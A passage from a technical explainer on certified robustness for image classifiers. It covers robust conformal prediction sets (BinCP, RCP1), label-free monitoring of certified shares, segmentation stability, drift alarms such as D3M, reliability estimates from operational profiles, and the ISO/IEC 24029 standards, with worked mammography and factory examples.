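Showing certificates only to trusted users, as Cullen and colleagues advise, doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the model, as Vo and colleagues assume. Other outputs can also reveal the radius. For a two-class Lipschitz network, anyone who sees the confidence can work out the margin, and from it the radius up to a constant factor. Even the decision to accept or reject an image shows whether its radius reaches ε. An operator who wants to keep radii private should therefore also hide the confidence and limit how often one person can submit variations of the same image.

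Training for larger margins raises the share of clean images whose certified radius reaches 2ε, which lowers the number of rejections an attacker can force. It also reduces accuracy, as it did for Hu and colleagues' ImageNet networks.

Vo and colleagues describe a stricter certificate for smoothing, which requires the winning class to keep a minimum lead throughout the certified radius. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the 69% vote share needed to pass the check corresponds to a lead of 38 percentage points. Requiring that lead at every image within ε of the clean one is equivalent to the 2ε condition, so it protects the same images.

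## Using certificates to guarantee that the true label is in a set of answers

With some labelled data, an operator can make a more direct claim about correctness than the $e/c$ bound on errors allows. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "normal or benign", and guarantees that, at a chosen rate, the set contains the true label. A small attack can break this guarantee, but certificates can restore it.

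### Building the sets

When the calibration data have no labels, the operator ranks the errors of a fast procedure. With labels, the operator ranks the model's scores for the true answers:

1. Collect $n$ labelled images that the model did not train on.
2. For each image, record the model's score for the true label, such as its softmax probability.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate γ, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $\lfloor (n+1)\gamma \rfloor$ as the threshold $q$.
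4. For each new image, return every label that scores at least $q$.

With 99 calibration images and a 90% target, γ is 10% and the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.20. If a new mammogram scores 0.55 for "normal", 0.35 for "benign" and 0.10 for "cancer", its set is {normal, benign}. If the scores were instead 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04, its set would be {normal}.

The ranking argument is the same as for calibration without labels. The set misses the true label only if the new image's true-label score is among the ten lowest of 100, so the set contains the true label with probability 90%. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces larger sets.

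The inclusion rate is the share of images whose set contains the true label. Papers on conformal prediction call it "coverage", a word that has a different meaning for systems that abstain. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over images and calibration sets, so the inclusion rate can be much lower for some kinds of image. It also varies with the calibration images used. The true inclusion rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90% with 99 calibration images, and about 1 point with 999.

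### Restoring the guarantee under attack

Suppose a clean image of a cancer scores 0.30 for "cancer", above the threshold of 0.20. An attacker who lowers this score to 0.05 removes the true label from the set. The ranking argument doesn't limit how often this happens, because the calibration images were clean and the received image was not. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked ordinary conformal sets on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, the inclusion rate fell to nearly zero at very small attack budgets.

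Robust conformal prediction accounts for the most an attacker could change each score. If a certificate proves that no change to the image within ε can move a score by more than 0.08, a true label that scored at least 0.20 on the clean image still scores at least 0.12 on the received one. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 therefore restores the 90% guarantee.

For most models, the possible change differs from image to image. The operator can then apply certificates in either of two places:

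- **To each new image.** The operator bounds the highest score that each label could have anywhere within ε of the received image, and keeps the label if this bound reaches $q$. The clean image is within ε, so every label in its ordinary set stays in the robust set.
- **To the calibration images.** The operator replaces each calibration score with a lower bound on its value within ε, and takes the threshold from these worst-case scores. The true label's score on a received image is at least its worst-case score around the clean image, so the ranking argument still applies.

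With certificates on each new image, an attacker within the budget can't turn {cancer} into {normal}, but may be able to turn it into {normal, cancer}, so one more image goes to a radiologist.

These bounds take little computation with a Lipschitz network. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build robust sets on datasets up to the size of ImageNet, with almost no more computation than ordinary conformal prediction.

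They also offer an audit for operators who want to keep the smaller, ordinary sets. It uses a second labelled sample to count how often the true label provably stays in the set under any attack within ε. If this holds for 780 of 1,000 images, the inclusion rate under attack is at least about 78%, less an allowance for sampling error. The second sample must be separate from the calibration data. Massena and colleagues found that two earlier papers had made a mistake similar to overfitting in their guarantees for ordinary sets under attack.

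### BinCP: one certificate for all images

Randomized smoothing can bound the scores of any model. Earlier methods bounded a label's average score over noisy copies of each image, or used the whole distribution of its scores, and typically needed about 10,000 copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, records for each copy only whether the label scores at least $t$.

1. Choose a share $p$. In their image experiments it was 60%.
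2. For each calibration image, score the true label on many noisy copies, and find the highest level that at least a share $p$ of the copies reach.
3. Sort these levels and take $t$ from position $\lfloor (n+1)\gamma \rfloor$, as before.
4. Calculate the lowest share to which an attack could reduce $p$: $p' = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \varepsilon/\sigma)$.
5. For each new image, return every label that scores at least $t$ on at least a share $p'$ of the noisy copies.

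With $p$ = 60%, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, $p'$ is 40%. Suppose "cancer" reaches $t$ on 62% of the copies of a clean image, so it belongs in the set. An attack within the budget can reduce this share to 42% at worst, which is still above $p'$, so "cancer" stays in the set.

BinCP needs only the certificate in step 4. This certificate depends on $p$, ε and σ but not on any image, so the operator computes it once. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski prove that certifying every calibration image or every new image would give the same sets. BinCP still needs the noisy copies, which account for most of the computation.

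The observed shares are estimates, so the operator uses lower bounds for the calibration images and upper bounds for the labels of a new image. All these bounds must hold at once. With 99 calibration images, ten classes and a total failure probability of 1%, each of the 109 bounds can have a failure probability of about 0.009%, and the operator calibrates for 91% coverage to guarantee 90%. In the example above, a label then needs to reach $t$ on only about 13% of copies if there are 150 of them, or 37% if there are 10,000, so using fewer copies lets more wrong labels into the set.

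Yes-or-no outcomes help here because the Clopper–Pearson bound for a share is usually tighter than the available bounds for an average. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that about 150 copies are enough for small sets on CIFAR-10. They compared BinCP with CAS, the best earlier smoothing method, using 2,000 copies as standard and averaging over 100 calibration samples. These are the CIFAR-10 results for a 90% target and σ = 0.25:

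| Attack budget (ℓ2) | CAS: inclusion rate | CAS: labels per set | BinCP: inclusion rate | BinCP: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 96.0% | 2.18 | 95.0% | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 2.79 | 96.9% | 2.39 |
| 0.37 | 99.1% | 3.87 | 98.1% | 2.86 |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 7.82 | 98.9% | 3.48 |

The inclusion rates exceed 90% because the sets are sized for the worst attack. BinCP's advantage is larger for stricter targets. With a 95% target and a budget of 0.25, its sets averaged 3.30 labels, compared with 6.75 for CAS. Even BinCP's sets are large for a problem with ten classes, so many of them would leave an operator without a usable answer. On ImageNet with a 90% target, CAS returned all 1,000 classes.

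### Successors that need one noisy copy or none

*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) introduces RCP1, which adds noise to each image only once. RCP1 certifies the inclusion rate instead of the scores. The formula in step 4 of BinCP also limits how far an attack can reduce the inclusion rate averaged over the noise, so the operator calibrates for a higher rate than the target. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, calibrating for 96.3% guarantees 90% under attack. With 99 calibration images, the threshold is the third-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. At ε = 0.75, the same guarantee requires at least 369 calibration images.

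RCP1's sets were about as large as those BinCP produced with 64 to 128 copies. With a denoiser and a large transformer, RCP1 took just under 3 minutes for 5,000 ImageNet images, while BinCP with 128 copies took almost 6 hours.

RCP1 gives a weaker guarantee than BinCP, which keeps every label from the clean image's set, apart from sampling failures. RCP1 only ensures that its sets contain the true label often enough on average over the noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can defeat it, and the same image can get noticeably different sets on different runs. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues extended the single-copy approach to unlabelled calibration data in ProxC, which approves predictions instead of returning sets.

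*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) scores only a representation of network traffic that the attacker can't change, so it doesn't need to bound the attack's effect. For example, if an attacker can pad packets but can't change how many packets a server sends back, a score based only on that number stays the same. The guarantee is then exact under such attacks. This suits systems where the operator knows which features an attacker controls, but it is hard to apply to images in which an attacker can change every pixel.

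### Acting on a set

An operator can act on a one-label set and pass a large set to a person. A two-label set is also usable if both labels lead to the same action. For example, if neither "normal" nor "benign" requires a recall, the system can close a case whose set is {normal, benign} and send any case whose set contains "cancer" to a radiologist.

The average set size doesn't reliably indicate how many cases the system can handle. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare two hypothetical methods for a problem like ImageNet. One returns a single label for half the images and all 1,000 for the rest, an average of 500.5, while the other returns 100 labels for every image. The first is more useful despite its larger average, so an operator should measure the share of sets small enough to act on.

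*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score designed to produce more sets with exactly one label. The method often greatly reduced the share of other sets, for example by 20%, while the average set size rose only slightly. It doesn't defend against attacks.

A set can also be empty. For problems with two classes, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is unlike the training data, and a set containing both labels as a sign that the input is ambiguous. Whether this interpretation is right depends on the score used. With softmax scores and a threshold of 0.80, an image that scores 0.55 for one class and 0.45 for the other gets an empty set, although it is ambiguous.

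### Why the 90% does not apply to one-label sets

Suppose a two-class system aims to include the true label 90% of the time, and it returns one label for 600 of 1,000 images and both labels for the other 400. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so the roughly 100 misses all fall among the 600 one-label sets, which gives those sets an error rate of about 16.7%.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues give the general formula for two classes. Empty sets always miss the true label, so their share comes off the total first:

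$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one label}) = \frac{\gamma - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one label})}.$$

An operator can estimate the error rate of single-label sets without further labels by counting the sets of each size. With a 10% miss rate, if 20 of 1,000 sets are empty and 600 have one label, the estimate is (100 − 20)/600, or 13.3%. With more than two classes, sets with several labels can also miss the true label, so the formula gives an upper limit. It also gives an upper limit for robust sets under attack, because their miss rate is at most γ. Like the $e/c$ bound, the formula divides the permitted errors by the share of predictions that the system accepts.

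The division magnifies any error in γ. If an unlucky calibration sample gives a true miss rate of 13% instead of 10%, the error rate in the first example rises from 16.7% to 21.7%. To keep errors among one-label sets below 5% when 60% of sets have one label, the operator needs a γ of 3%. But a smaller γ usually produces larger sets, so the operator has to recount the one-label sets. In one of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' experiments, no setting gave one-label sets for more than about 40% of inputs.

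#### Calibrating each class separately

Like ProxC's tolerance, a 90% inclusion rate allows the system to miss every cancer if cancers are rare. With labels, the operator can prevent this by setting the threshold for "cancer" using only calibration images of cancers, and doing the same for the other classes. At least 90% of cancer images then get a set that contains "cancer", on average over calibration samples. Using the lowest score from 99 cancer calibration images as the threshold raises this to 99%. The robust versions work the same way, because their certificates apply whatever the true class is.

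Labelled examples of the rare class may be hard to get. If one image in 100 shows a cancer, finding 99 cancers takes about 9,900 labelled images.

### Calibration data and drift

Unlike a certificate alone, a robust conformal set needs labelled calibration images that nobody has tampered with. As with ProxC, the clean versions of later images must also come from the same source as the calibration images. In screening, a reliable label can take years, so the calibration images may come from older scanners and a different group of patients.

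If the source changes, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a new scanner lowers the true-label scores, so that 25% fall below the threshold instead of 10%. The inclusion rate falls to 75%, and the operator can't measure the drop until new labels arrive. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski acknowledge that they have not linked robustness to small input changes with robustness to a change in the data.

The robust guarantee covers a new scanner if it moves every image by at most ε from what the old scanner would have produced, because the proof doesn't depend on what caused the change. If an attacker also alters the images, the combined change could exceed ε. Separate thresholds for each class protect against a change in how common the classes are, as long as the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Neither the robust guarantee nor separate thresholds help when patients have a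 form of the disease that the calibration images don't include.

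## Reporting certified stability over a stream of unlabelled inputs

While operators wait for labels, they can track how many predictions have certificates each week. These figures show how stable the predictions are and how much work goes to the fallback, but not how many predictions are correct.

### Figures that need no labels

| Running figure | How to calculate it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
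| Certified share at ε | Inputs with a certified radius of at least ε, divided by all inputs received | The share of predictions that provably no change of up to ε can alter |
| Certified share at other fixed radii, such as ε/2 and 2ε | The same, for each radius | How many predictions are close to gaining or losing a certificate |
| Distribution of radii | The median, with the 10th and 90th percentiles | Whether all the radii have moved or only those of some inputs |
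| Abstention rate | Predictions withheld, divided by all inputs received | The load on the fallback |

The abstention rate equals 100% minus the certified share only if the certificate is the only check. A system that also withholds low-confidence predictions abstains more often.

Each figure has sampling error. With 10,000 inputs and a certified share of 80%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.8 percentage points either way. For a clinic that sends only 200 images, it extends about 5.5 points.

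The certifier's settings also affect the figures. With randomized smoothing, increasing the number of noisy copies raises the certified share even if the model and the data stay the same. A higher share isn't always better either, since a classifier that always outputs the same class is perfectly stable but tells you nothing about the input.

### Two weeks in which the certified share misleads

Suppose a camera system inspects 10,000 metal parts a week and classifies each as "sound" or "defective". Before launch, inspectors labelled 10,000 parts to test it. In week 1, a lamp dims, which lowers the contrast of every image and moves it closer to the decision boundary, though very few images cross the boundary. The factory replaces the lamp. In week 2, the customer tightens the specification, so some scratches that were acceptable now count as defects. The last four rows of the table need labels,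 which inspectors supply months later.

| | Test before launch | Week 1: dim lamp | Week 2: stricter specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified at ε | 8,000 | 6,200 | 8,010 |
| Certified share | 80.0% | 62.0% | 80.1% |
| Certified and correct (labels) | 7,760 | 6,080 | 7,270 |
| Uncertified but correct (labels) | 1,740 | 3,420 | 1,630 |
| Accuracy (labels) | 95% | 95% | 89% |
| Error rate among certified predictions (labels) | 3.0% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

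In week 1, accuracy holds but the certified share falls by 18 points, so people have to inspect 1,800 more parts than usual. The median radius would fall too, which would suggest a cause that affects every image, such as lighting. If only the 10th percentile had fallen, the operator might look for a problem with one camera or one type of part.

In week 2, accuracy falls by six points while the certified share barely changes. The parts and their images are the same as before, and only the correct answers have changed. No figure calculated from the images and the model's outputs could reveal this change. The $e/c$ bound would be 6.2% if calculated from the old clean error rate, but 9.2% of the certified predictions are wrong.

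### Stability in image segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel, so it makes many predictions per image. Researchers usually report pixel accuracy under attack, which requires the true class of every pixel. Massena and colleagues use a label-free stability measure, a lower bound on the share of pixels that keep their predicted class under any attack of size at most ε.

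They use a Lipschitz network, so each pixel has a certified radius calculated from its own logit margin. But an attacker has one budget for the whole image. The Lipschitz bound limits the combined movement of all the logits, and in the ℓ2 norm the squares of the movements add up. An attack that changes several pixels at once therefore needs a budget ε with

$$\sum_{\text{changed pixels}} R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

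To find the largest number of pixels that could change, the operator sorts them by radius and adds up the squared radii, smallest first, stopping before the total exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose an image has five pixels and ε is 0.15, so that $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0225.

| Pixel | Certified radius | Square | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0081 | 0.0117 |
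| C | 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0261 |
| D | 0.14 | 0.0196 | 0.0457 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.1357 |

The total passes 0.0225 at the third pixel, so no attack can change more than two pixels, and the certified stability is 60%. Checking each pixel separately would certify only E, or 20%. The joint calculation gives a higher figure because the attacker can't use the whole budget on every pixel. However, it doesn't show which pixels will keep their class, since an attacker could change D instead of A and B.

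The same totals also give a lower bound on the budget an attacker needs. To change at least half of these pixels, the attacker must change three, which takes a budget of at least $\sqrt{0.0261}$, or about 0.16.

If labels showed that E was wrong, the certified pixel accuracy would be 40%, because E would count as lost from the start and A and B could still change. The stability would still be 60%.

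#### Street scenes

Massena and colleagues compared their network with randomized smoothing on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, using images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The comparison used certified pixel accuracy, which requires labels, but the running times could be measured without them.

| ℓ2 budget | Method | Certified pixel accuracy (labels) | Seconds per image | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
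| 0.10 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | about 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 53.5% | 59.8 | 60 |
| 0.10 | Smoothing | 83.1% | 62.1 | 80 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | about 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 38.9% | 60.3 | 60 |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 84.8% | 63.3 | 120 |

Smoothing was more accurate than the Lipschitz method with enough copies, but took about 600 times as long. Statistical tests for each pixel took up much of that time, so doubling the copies from 60 to 120 added only three seconds. The smoothing results come from 100 images and the Lipschitz results from the whole test set, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

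An average over all pixels can hide what happens to small objects. For the "person" class, Massena and colleagues calculated the worst possible overlap between the predicted and true areas, as a share of the two areas combined. This figure, which requires labels to calculate, was 47.4% without an attack but 3.8% at an attack budget of 0.10, where certified pixel accuracy was 81.8%. People cover few pixels, so an attacker can change the predictions for most of them within that budget. An operator should therefore calculate stability separately for each class or object that matters.

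#### Polyps

Massena and colleagues also trained a network to mark polyps in endoscopy images. Each model run took about 0.05 seconds. This result requires labels because it certifies the false-negative rate, the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. At a budget of 0.10, the certificate guarantees only that an attack can't raise the average rate above 61%, and at 0.30 the limit is 87%. Real attacks may do much less damage, because the calculation allows changes to the logits that no change to the image could produce.

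The version for deployment starts from a connected group of pixels that the network has marked as polyp. Without using labels, it calculates the smallest budget that could change at least 90% of them. If the five pixels in the earlier example were a detected polyp, an attacker would need a budget of at least 0.37 to erase it completely. A surgeon's team could use this budget to judge how hard a detection is to erase, but not whether the marked area is a polyp or whether the network has missed another one.

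### Why a figure from before launch may not carry over

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found that a certified share from a published paper or an earlier version of a team's model can be a badly wrong baseline for operation. They trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They did the same with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they contained frost. They ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image. They checked each network against its own predictions, so the results are certified shares and need no labels.

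| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Average certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The MNIST networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so an accuracy test would not have separated the robust networks from the others. Le and Cao chose budgets at which the certified share was falling quickly, where differences between networks are easiest to see. They also used ordinary training, and networks built for certification may vary less.

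To test whether a good seed stays good on new data, they split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' certified shares on each. The correlation between the halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but on the Mars images it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the budget. With only 50 images in each half, sampling error may explain some of this weakness.

Certified shares are comparable only when they come from the same weights and the same source of data. Operators can measure a new baseline without labels by running the final model on recent inputs that they believe nobody has altered. They should also run every new version of the model on a fixed set of perhaps 1,000 unlabelled images. If the certified share changes on this set, the cause is the model or the certifier, but if it changes only on the incoming stream, the cause is the data.

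### Certified share and D3M as drift alarms

With a baseline of 80% and 10,000 inputs a week, an alarm that triggers below 79% or above 81% would rarely go off by chance. In the factory example, it would go off in week 1, when accuracy was unchanged, but not in week 2, when accuracy had fallen.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed an alarm called D3M to ignore harmless changes of this kind. It relies on disagreement between several models that all fit the training data:

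1. Train a classifier with a range of plausible weights for its last layer, so that the operator can draw many slightly different versions of it.
2. Take a random batch of held-out inputs from the original source. For each version, count how often its predictions differ from the main classifier's, and record the highest disagreement rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. In operation, calculate the highest disagreement rate for each new batch. Raise an alarm if it is above, for example, 90% of the recorded rates.

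If 90% of the recorded rates were below 12%, a new batch at 18% would set off the alarm. The versions tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree where the training data don't settle the answer, and the classifier is also more likely to be wrong there. The second and third steps need no labels, and the third doesn't need the training data either.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on changes known to reduce accuracy, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. The table gives the share of batches that set off the alarm. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, has to retrain models during operation.

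| Change in the data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 69% | 24% | 82% |
| A new version of the CIFAR-10 test set | 40% | 74% | 37% | 83% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

D3M's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on heart disease data with 50 inputs. It did well when the change in the data was harmless. A model that predicted deaths among hospital patients kept nearly the same accuracy over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that methods that measure only how far the data have moved raised many alarms.

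Their proof that disagreement tracks accuracy assumes that the correct answer for a given input doesn't change. D3M would therefore also miss the stricter specification in week 2, since the images and the models' predictions would be the same as before.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with seven other methods, none of which used robustness certificates, and nobody appears to have published a test of D3M against a certificate-based alarm. An operator with labelled data from past changes could compare the two by setting both to the same false-alarm rate and counting how many harmful changes each detects. D3M has the stronger case for detecting falls in accuracy, because its designers built and tested it for that purpose.

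Such a test should also include an alarm based on the model's confidence. *Volatility in Certainty (VC)* (Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) measures how unevenly the gaps between the top two softmax probabilities are spread across a batch. As attacked images replaced more of the clean ones, the logarithm of this measure rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of about −0.94 on MNIST and −0.89 on CIFAR-10. The one-step attack was not designed to avoid detection, so the measure might do much worse against an attacker who knew about it.

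### From local robustness to a reliability estimate

Reliability engineers want to know how often a system will fail in use, which depends on the inputs it receives. They describe the expected mix of inputs with an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, combined such a profile with tests of local robustness. They divided the input space into small cells and estimated the probability $w_i$ that the next input falls in cell $i$ and the error rate $\lambda_i$ within that cell. The overall error rate is then

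$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i .$$

Suppose three cells have error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. If they receive 70%, 25% and 5% of inputs, the overall error rate is 1.3%. If the mix changes to 50%, 35% and 15%, the overall rate rises to 3.4%, although the classifier is the same.

The weights can be estimated from unlabelled inputs, but calculating the error rates requires the true class of each cell. Zhao and colleagues make the cells smaller than the distance between differently labelled examples and assume that each cell has only one true class, so one labelled example gives the class of its whole cell. For cells without a labelled example, they use a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts the cell as reliable and misses the kind of confident error that an operator most needs to find.

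The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and tested only the 23,000 most likely cells, which took about 43 hours at 6.7 seconds per cell. They estimated an error rate of 23.4%, compared with 8.5% on the ordinary test set. The two figures measure different things, because the cell tests also include altered versions of each image.

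*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extends the method and uses it in safety arguments for underwater and ground vehicles. Some later work keeps the usage weights but takes failure rates from test results. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language models that work together, and allows for uncertainty about the mix of tasks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates a classifier's failure rate from its observed successes and failures in operation, which requires labels.

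The weights given to different kinds of input can affect estimated reliability more than the choice of model does. In tests for *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed the model's estimated reliability. A simple weighted average would be 87% if nine in ten questions came from the easier set and 59% if nine in ten came from the harder one.

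An operator can use the same idea without dividing the input space into cells. If the last labelled check gave an error rate for each site or type of part, the operator can weight these rates by the current mix of inputs to estimate the overall error rate. This estimate accounts for a change in the mix, but not for a change in the error rate within a site or type.

### What the ISO/IEC standards ask for

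Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks (ISO, 2023) covers mathematical proofs. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. It also warns that a guarantee for one test sample doesn't extend to other samples.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. Its December 2025 draft (ISO, 2025) requires developers to document the changes the network should withstand and to justify their thresholds. Once the network is in use, they must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check the network against its original validation thresholds. Riskier uses need more frequent checks. The draft also recommends testing whether a move to different hardware or lower numerical precision has affected robustness. ISO has since registered a final draft for formal approval.

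The draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance, and performance normally means how often the outputs are correct. The certified share can therefore support only the part of an assessment about stability.

### A template for the report

The example entries cover week 2 in the factory and assume a Lipschitz network and an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. The team has no labels for that week at the time of writing.

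| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and certifier | Model version 3.1, certifier version 1.4, both unchanged since launch |
| Threat | Someone alters the image file between the camera and the classifier; rotations, stickers and changes to the part itself are not covered |
| Norm and radius | ℓ2 distance of 0.25, for pixel values from 0 to 1, before preprocessing |
| Guarantee type | Pointwise and certain, apart from rounding errors |
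| Inputs | All 10,000 images received from 16 to 20 November 2026 |
| Certified share | 80.1% (95% confidence interval 79.3% to 80.9%); 80.0% at launch |
| Abstentions | 1,990 parts, all sent to inspectors |
| Last labelled check | 1 September 2026, 10,000 parts: 95% accuracy overall, 3.0% errors among certified predictions |
| Known changes since that check | Customer tightened the specification on 16 November; no labelled parts yet under the new rules |
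| Claim | No change of up to 0.25 to the received image would alter any of these 8,010 predictions; their current accuracy is unknown |
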